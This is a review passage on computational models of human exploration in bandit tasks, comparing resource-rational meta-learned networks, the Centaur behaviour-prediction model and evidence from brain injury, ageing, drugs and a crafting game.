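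The parameter C is also more flexible than an ordinary numerical parameter. Binz and Schulz give its range as 1, 2, and so on up to 10,000, with a trained network for each value. BIC's penalty for choosing among them is 5.3 points. Treating them as 10,000 separate hypotheses, only one of which fits, would raise the penalty to 2 ln 10,000, or 18.4 points. Over 44 people the difference is 577 points, almost the whole gap. This is the largest reasonable penalty, since networks with similar limits should behave similarly and many would fit a person about equally well. But if the networks also differ in accidental ways, the best of so many will fit partly by chance.

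Binz and Schulz repeated the comparison with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which approximates how well a model would predict new data and penalizes each parameter by 2 points instead of BIC's 5.3. The results were fully consistent, so the ranking doesn't depend on the heavier penalty. If the BIC totals are sums over people, the AIC gap between the hybrid model and RR-RL² should be about 451 points. However, the AIC comparison still counts C as one parameter and doesn't add lapses or side preferences to the hybrid model.

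A direct test would be to choose C and ε using 15 of a person's games and then predict the other five. A network that fit the first 15 games only by chance would have no advantage in predicting the rest. Binz and Schulz do not report such a test.

There is also a mismatch between the networks that they trained and the model that they scored. In training, a network keeps one draw of its weights for a whole game. To score people, Binz and Schulz averaged the choice probabilities of ten draws separately at every choice. With π for the probability that a draw gives to a person's choice, the two calculations for one game are:

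- as scored: product over choices of (average over draws of π)
- as trained: average over draws of (product over choices of π)

Suppose one draw of the network always picks the left arm and another always picks the right. The model as trained predicts that a person will choose the same arm throughout, but the model as scored gives each arm a 50% chance at every choice. Averaging over draws at each choice may describe people better than any single limited network does. If so, part of the model's advantage over the hybrid model would come from the averaging.

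The unclear figure for payoff noise in Binz and Schulz's paper could also affect the comparison. Binz and Endres give a standard deviation of √10 for the same game, which agrees with other descriptions of the experiment. If Binz and Schulz used 1 in the analysis, the hybrid model would treat an untried arm as ten times as uncertain as one tried once, when the true ratio is about three. The networks would also have trained on the wrong game, so it isn't clear which side the error would help. Binz and Schulz's released code should show which figure they used.

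The comparison supports RR-RL² over this particular hybrid regression, but it leaves open how much of the lead comes from the limit on description length. RR-RL² may have won because a network trained on ten-round games can learn to explore less as the end approaches, while the hybrid applies the same weights from the first choice to the last. A hybrid model whose information bonus declined during the game could also explore less near the end, without any theory of limited storage.

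### Newer competitors

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) later trained networks with only one to four units on the choices of people and animals in reward-learning tasks. They found that these networks often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models did. With RR-RL², by contrast, researchers use human data only to select C and ε.

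The two approaches also limit different resources. A two-unit network has very little short-term memory because it can carry only two numbers from one choice to the next, while RR-RL² has 128 units but imprecise weights. If a two-unit network predicted the choices of Gershman's participants as well as RR-RL² does, limited memory during the game would be a serious alternative explanation to limited storage for the weights. It would also be much easier to work out what two numbers represent than what 128 do.

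Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human behavior, is at the other extreme. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained a small set of added parameters on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. The comparison on Gershman's data lacked this kind of held-out test.

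Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models, and it did better than they did in all but one experiment. The data included the horizon task, a two-armed bandit and a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs, so Centaur has been tested on a much wider range of exploration tasks than RR-RL².

The researchers also had Centaur play the horizon task by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. This is a harder test because a model that predicts each next choice well can still behave oddly when it has no human choices to follow. Centaur averaged 54.1 points per choice and people averaged 52.8, a difference within the 3-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Its information bonuses covered a range similar to people's.

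They then tried the apple-tree game of Dubois and Hauser, a three-option task that wasn't in the training data:

| Model | Loss per choice in the apple-tree game (nats) |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.42 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model fitted to the horizon task | 0.98 |
| Guessing | 1.10 |

These gaps are far larger than the 0.02 nats between RR-RL² and the hybrid model, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. Binz and Schulz fitted the hybrid's weights to each person. Binz, Akata and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody in each cognitive model, and in the apple-tree game these parameters came from a different task. Centaur's input, however, includes everything a participant has done so far in the session. By the tenth game, its predictions can reflect that this person prefers the left button or rarely explores, while the cognitive model still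 predicts the choices of an average participant.

The researchers' own check suggests that this history matters a great deal. In two experiments on gambles and delayed rewards, they asked Centaur to predict each response without seeing the earlier ones, and it only matched the specialised models. Neither experiment involved exploration, where even a simple model needs the current game's payoffs. A fair test of exploration would keep those payoffs but either remove the person's earlier games or let the cognitive model adjust to the person as the session goes on.

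Other researchers search for readable programs that predict choices instead of training networks to do so. Pablo Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly improve short programs, using data from people, rats and fruit flies as they made repeated choices and learned from reward. The best programs predicted choices better than leading hand-built models in all three species, but the task wasn't designed to separate directed from random exploration.

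Program search could offer a check on RR-RL². A search for programs that earn many points is also a resource-rational analysis if it penalizes longer programs, with description length measured in lines of code instead of noisy weights. The two measures can rank strategies differently. A UCB rule, for example, is short in code but has a long description length in a recurrent network. If people's strategies followed the order of description length for networks rather than for programs, that would support the particular kind of limit that Binz and Schulz chose.

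Another possibility is to keep meta-learning but change the training games. RR-RL² trains on the same distribution of games that the participants faced, but people don't grow up playing those games. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz and colleagues propose training on a collection of real-world decisions, which is possible because meta-learning needs only examples, not a formula for how the world produces them. Akshay Jagadish and colleagues later had language models generate realistic tasks and trained networks on these. They tested the networks on learning functions, learning categories and making decisions, so the method has not yet been tested on exploration. Realistic training could matter for exploration because payoffs often change outside the laboratory, and a person who expects them to change has reason to keep checking the arm that looks worse.

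### Predicting choices and explaining them

Centaur would probably be the model to choose if only prediction mattered. But a model can predict that someone will repeat their last choice without explaining why. RR-RL² offers an explanation, which is that people explore in the way that earns the most for a mind with a given amount of storage. How well the model predicts choices does not settle whether this explanation is right.

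Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind because it proposes no mental mechanisms. Their best argument is that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict this pattern if it appeared in its data. If a model could fit almost any regular behavior, its fit to people's actual behavior gives it little support.

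Binz, Akata and colleagues have evidence that the finished model, Centaur, is tuned to humans. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35% of the time. However, the objection is about what Centaur could have learned, which these results don't show.

Orr and colleagues also object to Centaur's size, but they overstate the problem. They calculate that there is 14 million times more model than data, but their own figures of 16 bits per parameter and 5 bits per choice give a ratio of about 22,000. The extra training adjusted only 0.15% of the parameters, or about ten for every human choice. That is still a lot compared with a model that has two or three parameters per person.

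The critics point out that bounded rationality means something only if a researcher specifies the bounds, and this applies directly to exploration. Centaur has no specified bounds, so it can reproduce the behavior of a person who explores too little but can't show whether that person is saving effort, has forgotten a payoff or dislikes uncertainty. RR-RL² has a specified bound, so its errors can be more informative.

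*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tries to measure the difference between matching behavior and matching its causes. It compares Centaur's performance score with a score for whether its structure contains the mechanisms that a theory requires. The comparison covers the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two situations, where a second choice can bring a reward. A "model-based" player works out which first choice is likely to lead to the better situation. Centaur reproduces the mix of players who do and don't plan this way, but scores zero for the planning mechanism because it has no explicit one.

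This scoring rule is too strict for a trained network. RR-RL² has no explicit mechanism for tracking uncertainty either, yet its choices respond to uncertainty, so the network must represent it somehow. To show that a mechanism is absent, a researcher would have to examine the network's internal workings as well as its design. Binz, Akata and colleagues suggest examining Centaur's internal workings to find new hypotheses about people.

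A predictive model can help researchers improve an explanation even if the model doesn't provide one itself. In a task where people chose between products using expert ratings, Binz, Akata and colleagues began with a strategy proposed by another language model. They turned it into a simple formula, which had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Then they inspected the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formula did. In the cases they describe, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised formula that combined the two considerations had an AIC of 71.7. The researchers based the revision on the same data they used to score it, so it still needs to be tested on a new sample, but readers can interpret the formula as a claim about how people choose.

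A researcher could use the same method to find what RR-RL² is missing, by collecting the choices that Centaur or a tiny network predicts well but RR-RL² does not. If most of them were opening moves or repetitions of the last choice, the storage theory could be kept and these habits added to it. If most of them occurred when one arm was much more uncertain than the other, the theory's account of exploration itself would be wrong.

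Even if RR-RL² predicts behaviour well, it is only a partial explanation. Binz and Endres said they wanted their version to test whether people's decisions can be characterised as resource-rational, not to explain how the mind arrives at them. Binz and colleagues accept that the burden of proof lies with meta-learning when an established Bayesian model makes the same predictions. In a commentary on their article, Adam Sanborn, Haijiang Yan and Christian Tsvetkov warned that explaining people's biases by constraining networks would be unwieldy. They proposed combining meta-learned models with models of mental processes, such as sampling from one's beliefs. In another commentary, Erin Grant called for using other kinds of evidence to constrain meta-learned models more strongly.

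Grant's advice applies well to C, which is currently a number that a researcher infers from a person's choices and then uses to account for those same choices. If C measures a real capacity, a network trained on longer games under the limit fitted to someone's ten-round games should predict how that person plays the longer ones. The person's C should also stay roughly the same from month to month and not change merely because the payoffs are larger. The hybrid model makes no such predictions about its three weights, so confirming these predictions for C would be much better evidence for limited storage than a further gain of 0.02 nats per choice.

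## Evidence from brain injury, brain intervention and age

If the fitted limit C measures a real capacity, people whose capacity changes should explore like networks with a different limit. Researchers can't ask someone to use a shorter algorithm, so Binz and Schulz studied patients with brain damage and adolescents instead. They predicted that networks with short descriptions would behave like the patients, and that lengthening the description would change a network's behavior much as growing up changes a person's.

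Both predictions assume that injury and immaturity shorten the algorithm a person can use, but nobody has measured whether they do. A lesion can change many things besides capacity, such as how someone learns from losses or how much they care about later rewards. A match between networks and people is therefore most informative where these rival explanations predict a different result.

### Patients who keep choosing the losing decks

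Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card brings a gain, and some also carry a penalty. In the version that Binz and Schulz simulated, ten cards from each deck pay as follows:

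| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One of them, known as E.V.R., had normal intelligence and memory but repeatedly made decisions that harmed him. The 44 healthy participants tried every deck, returned for a while to A and B, and then moved to C and D. The patients began in the same way but kept going back to A and B, which they chose more than half the time.

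Underweighting the penalties can explain this. If a player counts only a fraction w of each penalty, a card from A or B seems worth 100 − 125w dollars and a card from C or D seems worth 50 − 25w, so the bad decks look better whenever w is below one half. General noise can't explain it, because someone who chose at random would pick the bad decks only half the time.

Binz and Schulz found that networks with tight limits behaved as if they underweighted penalties. They trained networks on many four-armed games with steady gains and irregular losses, then had them play the Iowa game. Networks with long descriptions mostly chose the good decks, while those with sufficiently short ones mostly chose the bad decks. Binz and Schulz explain that a limited agent learns what is easiest to estimate. One card is enough to learn a deck's gain, but estimating its average penalty takes many cards.

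This shortcut works well in the training games, where each arm's gain and average loss varied independently between 0 and 150 points. An agent that always picked the arm with the largest gain would gain 120 points and lose 75 per choice on average, for a net 45. Choosing at random would net zero on average, and an agent that knew every arm's true average would net about 64. The shortcut therefore earns about 70% of the possible reward without learning anything about losses. In the Iowa game it loses 25 points per choice, because the decks with the largest gains also have the largest penalties.

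The match with patients therefore depends on the training games as well as on the limit on description length. Outside the laboratory, unusually high payoffs often come with unusually high risks. A network trained on games with that pattern might learn to avoid options with large gains, even with a short description. Binz and Schulz don't report training networks on such games.

Bechara and colleagues instead attributed the patients' choices to insensitivity to future consequences. To rule out a craving for reward or indifference to punishment, they reversed the game, making the punishment immediate and the reward delayed. The immediate punishment then influenced patients more than the delayed reward did. A network that learns whichever part of the payoff is steady should do the same, so this result also fits the storage explanation. But Bechara and colleagues described the result only as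 an unpublished finding, and Binz and Schulz didn't simulate the reversed game.

### Trouble with reversals, or too little storage?

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, offered a more specific explanation. In the Iowa game, the high-paying decks look attractive at first, and players must overcome that attraction as losses build up. They found that trouble with this reversal largely explained the poor play of patients with ventromedial damage. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, also played badly, but trouble with reversals did not explain their results.

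Someone who struggles only with reversals should do much better if the cards are shuffled, because penalties can then appear early, so there is less to unlearn. Binz and Schulz shuffled the cards within each block of ten, and their short networks still preferred the bad decks. The networks therefore fail for a different reason from the one Fellows and Farah identified in the patients.

Bechara et al. (2005) rejected the reversal explanation because many patients with ventromedial damage do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which also requires people to abandon a rule that used to work. Some patients understand which decks are bad and choose them anyway. This is a problem for the storage explanation too, because a short network fails by never properly learning about the penalties.

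Other patients' results are also hard to reconcile with a general loss of capacity. Bechara and colleagues tested nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and they played as well as healthy people even though several had memory problems. If brain damage simply shortened a person's algorithm, some of them should have struggled too. To fit these results, the limit would have to apply to a particular system that values options, but RR-RL² has no separate systems. Fellows and Farah's dorsolateral patients complicate this comparison, because Bechara and colleagues' group also included people with dorsolateral damage.

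The simulation also treats injury as if the patient had grown up with it. Binz and Schulz trained each short network from the beginning under its own limit, so it could learn the best use of its storage over millions of choices. Someone injured as an adult learned to decide with a healthy brain and then lost part of it, and what remains may not be the best algorithm of its size. A closer simulation would train a network with a loose limit, damage its weights, and test it without further training. If the damaged network chose at random, the patients' preference for bad decks would have to come from relearning after the injury or from something other than storage.

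Finally, the comparison is qualitative. Binz and Schulz compared the overall proportions of good and bad choices but didn't fit the networks to individual patients or test whether they fit better than a reversal-learning model. The proportions are also better evidence of how people learn values than of how they explore, since someone can pick deck B to learn about it or because they think it pays well.

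### Adolescents who use the horizon

The horizon task gives a better measure of exploration. Leah Somerville and colleagues (2017) had 147 people aged 12 to 28 play 160 games each. When players had more information about one machine than the other, the researchers counted choosing the less familiar machine as directed exploration. When players had equal information about both, they counted choosing the machine with the lower average as random exploration. Players did both more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. This increase was larger in older participants for directed exploration, but not for random exploration.

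Binz and Schulz trained networks with limits from 100 to 10,000 nats on the same games and repeated the analysis with description length in place of age:

| Effect in the networks | Directed exploration | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| More choices left | F = 56.50, p < 0.001 | F = 6.80, p = 0.01 |
| Does the effect grow with description length? | F = 17.48, p < 0.001 | F = 0.02, p = 0.89 |

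The direction matches well, and general noise wouldn't produce this pattern. A player must work out which machine is less familiar and how much that matters with six choices left, so it makes sense that a network needs more storage to do this well. The training rewarded only points, so the researchers didn't build the pattern in.

The match is weaker in size, since description length affected directed exploration only about half as much as age did in people. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect payoffs to be noisier than they are, so they retrained the networks with 50% more noise, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. People also chose the lower machine more often than the networks did, whatever the horizon. Binz and Schulz suggest adding random lapses to the networks, which would make such choices more common overall but no more dependent on the horizon.

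The flat result for random exploration is partly a floor effect. The horizon explained only about 3% of the variation in the networks' random exploration, compared with 20% for directed exploration, so no network had much horizon-driven randomness for description length to change.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that adolescents are gaining storage. Binz and Endres noted that a tighter storage limit is mathematically equivalent to less experience, and a 12-year-old has less experience than a 28-year-old. Adolescents may also care less about later points. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that directed exploration was related to how steeply 82 adults discounted later rewards. A player who cares little about the next five choices has little reason to gather information for them, however much storage they have. Binz and Schulz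 could check whether networks that discount later rewards more steeply also resemble younger players.

### Children

If description length grows with age, children should use even less directed exploration than adolescents. But Eric Schulz and others (2019) found that children aged 7 to 11 favoured uncertain options more than adults did in a larger search game, and Björn Meder and others later reported directed exploration in children as young as four. These games had many more options than the horizon task and didn't vary the number of choices left, so they measured how much children like uncertain options, not whether children seek them more when information is useful. Children could be keen to explore and still be bad at adjusting to the horizon. Even so, it isn't obvious from the networks why a short description length would produce a strong preference for uncertainty, because in the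 two-armed game an information bonus appeared only in networks with long descriptions.

The evidence on randomness fits the networks better. Giron and others found that choices became less random from childhood to adulthood. Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, reached a similar conclusion with the apple-tree game, in which players can pick from a kind of tree they know is poor. They tested 26 children aged 8 or 9, 38 adolescents aged 12 or 13, and 33 aged 16 or 17. The oldest group picked the poor tree least often (p = 0.009 for the difference between age groups) and had the lowest fitted rate of blind choice (p = 0.028). The two younger groups did not differ, so the change seems to happen in mid-adolescence.

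This is consistent with Somerville and colleagues' finding that random exploration stays constant with age, because they measured the increase from short games to long ones. Dubois and colleagues found an age difference in the overall level of blind choice, but no sign that the increase changed with age (p = 0.45). Together, the results suggest that adolescents become less erratic overall but still choose more variably when information is useful. Shorter networks are also more erratic in the two-armed game, although this comes largely from the noise that Binz and Schulz's method adds to the weights.

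Dubois and colleagues explain their result in terms of resources, since blind choice requires no memory and almost no calculation. But participants received the same £7 voucher however well they played, so the younger ones may have taken less care. Randomness early in life could also be useful in itself. According to *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, its decline may let people try many options when young and settle on the best ones by adulthood. On that view, a child with unlimited memory should still explore more than an adult, because the child has more years to use what they learn.

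### Older adults

Ageing offers a way to check this explanation because some mental capacities decline late in life. If the same limit affects exploration in adolescence and old age, older people should, like adolescents, show less horizon-driven directed exploration than younger adults but about the same amount of horizon-driven random exploration.

Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, found nearly the reverse when they compared 157 people aged 65 to 74 with 141 aged 18 to 30 on the horizon task. Older people had a smaller information bonus whether they had one choice left or six, so they liked unfamiliar machines less overall. Their bonus rose with the horizon about as clearly as that of younger people, which means they adjusted their directed exploration normally. Decision noise was similar in the two groups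 with one choice left but rose less in the older group with six left, so older people adjusted their random exploration less.

Older and younger people both chose the better machine about 76% of the time, and older people did better on the first two choices of long games because they chose less erratically. Like Wu and colleagues, Phelps and colleagues fitted choices and response times with a model in which evidence builds up to a threshold. Older people's evidence about reward was weaker in short games, but their threshold was higher in both kinds of game, so they took longer and made fewer mistakes. Phelps and colleagues calculated that older people's choices would have been 18.5% noisier in short games and 29.4% noisier in long ones if they had used younger people's threshold.

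Using extra time to make up for poor evidence is a sensible response to a limit, and to that extent it supports resource rationality. It doesn't support an account that limits only description length, since every RR-RL² network uses the same amount of computation for each choice. Within each group, people with weaker evidence didn't tend to have higher thresholds, which weakens the case for compensation. Older people may just prefer accuracy to speed, which didn't reduce their pay here because they received $20 per hour regardless of their score.

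The sample probably also underestimates how much ageing reduces capacity. Phelps and colleagues excluded 40 of the 201 older volunteers for scoring below 26 on a test of general cognition, and the rest had about three years more education than the younger group. But if capacity had hardly declined in this sample, the networks would predict hardly any difference in exploration between the age groups, and there were several differences.

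### Changing the brain directly

Age groups differ in experience, motivation and education as well as in their brains. Researchers can avoid these differences by briefly changing brain activity and comparing each person with themselves.

Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. In a separate session, they applied the pulses to a control site at the top of the head. Participants played 160 games of the horizon task after each round of pulses. Among the 25 people with complete data, pulses to the frontopolar cortex weakened the effect of the horizon on directed exploration (p = 0.036). In the fitted model, the information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points. Random exploration didn't change significantly, and neither did its increase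 with the horizon (p = 0.28).

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Zajkowski and colleagues planned for 16 participants but increased the number to 31 after reviewers commented on the study. Adding participants once the first results are known makes a p-value near 0.05 less reliable. The pulses may also have reached neighbouring regions, including the ventromedial cortex, which is damaged in patients like E.V.R.

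Shortening a network's description produces the same pattern of effects, so this result is compatible with a single storage limit. However, a network with a short description has had a long time to find the best strategy for its size, while the participants began playing immediately after 40 seconds of stimulation. They could have switched to a simpler strategy they already knew or lost track of which machine was less familiar.

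A drug seems to have had the opposite effect. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, 22 students played the horizon task once after taking atomoxetine, which raises levels of noradrenaline in the brain, and once after a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The drug had no detectable effect on the information bonus (p = 0.60), but it reduced the rise in decision noise from short games to long ones (p < 0.01). The published group averages give these increases, in points:

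| Information about the two machines | Choices left | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Equal | 11 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Unequal | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Unequal | 11 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The effect is uneven, and it reverses with equal information and six choices left. The researchers had also predicted that more noradrenaline would increase random exploration. Propranolol also seemed to reduce randomness in the apple-tree game, even though it blocks part of noradrenaline's action. Noradrenaline may have its greatest effect at intermediate levels, or one of these findings may not hold up in a larger sample. Atomoxetine also raises dopamine levels in the prefrontal cortex, so the change may not be due to noradrenaline at all.

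### Brain scans and genes

Tomov and colleagues linked relative uncertainty to the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and total uncertainty to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but their brain scans separate the two less cleanly than the study's summary suggests. The rostrolateral cortex is another name for the frontopolar region that Zajkowski and colleagues stimulated. Its signal was not significant in a whole-brain search after correction for the number of places tested, but it was significant at a location taken from an earlier study (p = 0.003). Activity there tracked relative uncertainty significantly more closely than total uncertainty. Dorsolateral activity tracked total uncertainty (p = 0.002), but not significantly more closely than relative uncertainty (p = 0.09).

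Tomov and colleagues also used brain activity to predict choices. Adding the dorsolateral estimate of total uncertainty to the hybrid model improved its BIC by 51 points, while adding the rostrolateral estimate of relative uncertainty improved it by only 3. Swapping the regions, so that each supplied the other kind of uncertainty, made the BIC worse. The evidence for a link with behavior is therefore strongest for total uncertainty, although the stimulation experiment supports a role for relative uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues propose disrupting the dorsolateral region to see whether only random exploration changes.

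Genetic evidence is less clear. *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, 2018) tested 116 people who had published their own genetic data. People with a variant thought to raise dopamine in the prefrontal cortex responded more to relative uncertainty, but their choices were also noisier overall. A variant in a second gene, which affects dopamine's action deeper in the brain, was associated with how much people responded to total uncertainty. In one of two analyses, it was also associated with directed exploration. A sample of 116 is very small for linking common gene variants to behavior, so these associations are tentative until they are replicated.

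### Can one limit explain the separate effects?

Researchers often conclude from such results that directed and random exploration depend on different systems. Binz and Schulz's simulation shows that an effect on one but not the other isn't enough to establish this. Their networks have a single limit, on storage, and changing it alters horizon-driven directed exploration but not the random kind. A strategy that needs more storage will suffer first when storage runs short. The effects of adolescence and frontopolar stimulation could therefore both come from changes in one capacity.

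The two calculations could also share a capacity limit even if they rely on separate brain regions, just as two programs can take up space on the same disk. They would then compete, so making relative uncertainty harder to track should leave people less capacity for tracking total uncertainty and change their random exploration. None of these studies tested for such competition.

A single limit can't explain the results for atomoxetine and older age, where random exploration changed but horizon-driven directed exploration did not. No change in the networks' description length produces this pattern, because their horizon-driven random exploration stays about the same from 100 to 10,000 nats. The drug result is fragile, but the ageing study had nearly 300 participants, and an earlier, smaller study by Jack-Morgan Mizell and others found the same pattern, though some people took part in both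 studies.

Differences between healthy people raise a similar problem. Among 277 people who played the horizon task, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who did more directed exploration also tended to do more random exploration (r = 0.29). If people differed mainly in description length, the two should be almost unrelated, since only directed exploration would vary with it. Zajkowski and colleagues suggest that a general drive to explore sets the level of both. The correlation could also arise if some people give payoffs less weight in long games, a possibility Wang and Wilson raised.

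A resource-rational model with limits on both storage and thinking time could probably accommodate all of these findings. Storage might grow during adolescence, while older people might spend more time on each choice to make up for weaker evidence. But with two limits to adjust, the model could fit almost any combination of effects, unless researchers said beforehand which limit should change with a drug, a lesion or age.

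## Tests beyond short bandit games

Most of the evidence for the resource-rational account comes from games with two to four arms and fairly few choices. In the smallest of these, a computer can find the optimal policy in moments, so the need for shortcuts is modest. Outside the laboratory, people often have more options than they could try, know something about them in advance, and can apply what they learn in one situation to the next. If limited computation shapes exploration, it should matter at least as much in these settings.

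### Options that resemble one another

Eric Schulz and others (2019) analysed 1,613,967 orders from 195,333 customers of an online food-delivery service, about eight per customer. They applied models from the laboratory to these orders and concluded that uncertainty directed customers' exploration and that customers used their experience of some restaurants to judge others.

A researcher can't tell from orders alone why a customer switched restaurants. Someone who tries a new restaurant may want to learn about it, but may also be tired of the usual one, have guests or have found a discount. The delivery service may also be promoting new restaurants, which often are the ones with short track records. Repeat orders are ambiguous too, since people can come to like what they eat often. In the horizon task, the experimenter deals with such problems by dictating the first four choices and changing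 how many remain. A researcher studying delivery orders doesn't control the customer's early choices or know how many more orders the customer expects to place.

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, studied generalisation in a controlled experiment. Their 129 participants searched among 64 options with only 20 choices per round. In one version, the options were squares on an 8 × 8 grid, and neighbouring squares had similar average payoffs. In the other, the options were striped patterns that differed in tilt and number of stripes, and similar patterns had similar average payoffs.

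The researchers modelled generalisation with Gaussian process regression, a form of Bayesian learning in which one payoff changes beliefs about every similar option. The assumed correlation between two options at distance d is

correlation = exp(−d² / 2λ²)

where λ sets how widely the learner generalises. Suppose λ is 2, as in the less regular of the study's two kinds of environment, and take the variances from the two-arm game. A player tries one square and receives either 8 or −8. With a bonus of half a point per point of standard deviation, the UCB scores are:

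| Square | Correlation with the tried square | Standard deviation | Score after a payoff of 8 | Score after a payoff of −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tried square | 1 | 3.02 | 8.78 | −5.76 |
| One step away | 0.88 | 5.40 | 9.12 | −3.72 |
| Three steps away | 0.32 | 9.51 | 7.12 | 2.39 |
| Seven steps away | 0.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

After a high payoff, an adjacent square is the most attractive choice, while after a low payoff a distant one is. The participants did move further after low payoffs.

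Wu and colleagues compared this model with one that learns about each option separately. They fitted each model to all but one of a person's rounds and used it to predict the round left out, a safeguard that Binz and Schulz's comparison lacked. The generalising model predicted better for 93 of the 129 people on the grid and for 85 of them with the patterns. Both models contained an information bonus, so the result is evidence that people generalise but doesn't test whether they use the bonus.

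The fitted parameters are more relevant to limited resources. People generalised about as widely in both versions, but with the patterns their information bonus was much smaller and their choices were more random. This resembles the effect of memory load in Cogliati Dezza and colleagues' card game, although students in that game might have lost track of which deck was new. In Wu and colleagues' task, people's confidence ratings followed the model's uncertainty, and their judgments of untried options were equally accurate in both versions, so they seem to have had the knowledge without using it to explore. But they gave these ratings only when asked, near the end of the last round, and may not have worked out their uncertainty before ordinary choices. Wu and colleagues can't explain the difference, and they didn't measure the effort either version required.

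A single limit explains one result from patients less well. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* (2026) used the same kind of grid, with 25 choices per round. If Parkinson's only shortened the algorithm patients could use, directed exploration should have fallen, as it does in Binz and Schulz's networks. Directed exploration rose instead, which suggests that dopamine affects something other than general capacity, perhaps how people value information.

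There is also evidence that a rule from one task can predict choices in another. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026) describes formulas that researchers extracted from neural networks in a task where people sampled dots from patches. The researchers then applied the formulas to a two-armed bandit with 89 participants, replacing the number of dots sampled with the number of times a person had chosen an arm. The formulas predicted choices better than UCB for nearly every participant. People may therefore value information similarly in the two tasks, though not quite as the standard UCB bonus assumes.

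### A game in which choices create new options

In a bandit task, every arm is available from the start, but many real choices open up further choices, as learning to read does. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied such choices in Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air. They can combine fire and earth to make lava, for example, and then use lava in other combinations. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible combinations, of which only 3,452 (1.3%) produce anything.

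The data cover 29,493 people who started playing during three weeks in June 2019. They tried 4,691,033 combinations, an average of 158 each, and ended with an average of 51 elements. The game gave them no money or other outside reward.

Brändle and colleagues compared two reasons for trying a combination. One is uncertainty about its elements, which they calculated much as in the count-based version of UCB:

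uncertainty of an element = √[log T / (t + 1)]

Here T is the number of combinations the player has tried and t is how often the player has used the element. The other reason is empowerment, the number of new elements the result could help make. For example, life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 other elements, whereas life and space make an alien, which leads to one.

Players don't know the recipes in advance, but they can guess that a human will be more useful than an alien. To approximate such guesses, the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of words and part of the recipe list, then calculated

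empowerment of a combination = P(it works) × sum over elements e of [P(it makes e) × number of elements e leads to]

They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. In predicting the choice, empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22.

The first figure overstates the separate role of empowerment. A combination that fails can't empower anyone, so a player who wanted only to make something new would also favour combinations with high empowerment scores. When the researchers matched each choice with an alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure, the weight on empowerment was between 0.06 and 0.08. That analysis used the true recipes instead of the networks' guesses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the original weight probably reflects a wish to succeed. The evidence for directed exploration is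 also weak, because tests on simulated players showed that the method can't fully distinguish it from random exploration.

Players also showed a strong preference, partly out of habit, for elements they had just used. Another reason was that elements from a failed attempt stay on the screen, but the preference persisted in a version without this feature. Empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers accounted for this preference.

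The observational data leave other explanations open, because some players may have followed guides that list productive combinations, and players decided for themselves when to stop. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with two smaller versions of the game, paying 10 cents for each new element. In one version, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures, while in the other, 98 people played with the same recipes but saw scrambled pictures and invented names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 with meaningful elements and −0.05 with meaningless ones, while uncertainty had a weight of 0.09 in both versions. People therefore used their knowledge of the world to choose what to try, which a bandit task with unlabelled arms would not have shown.

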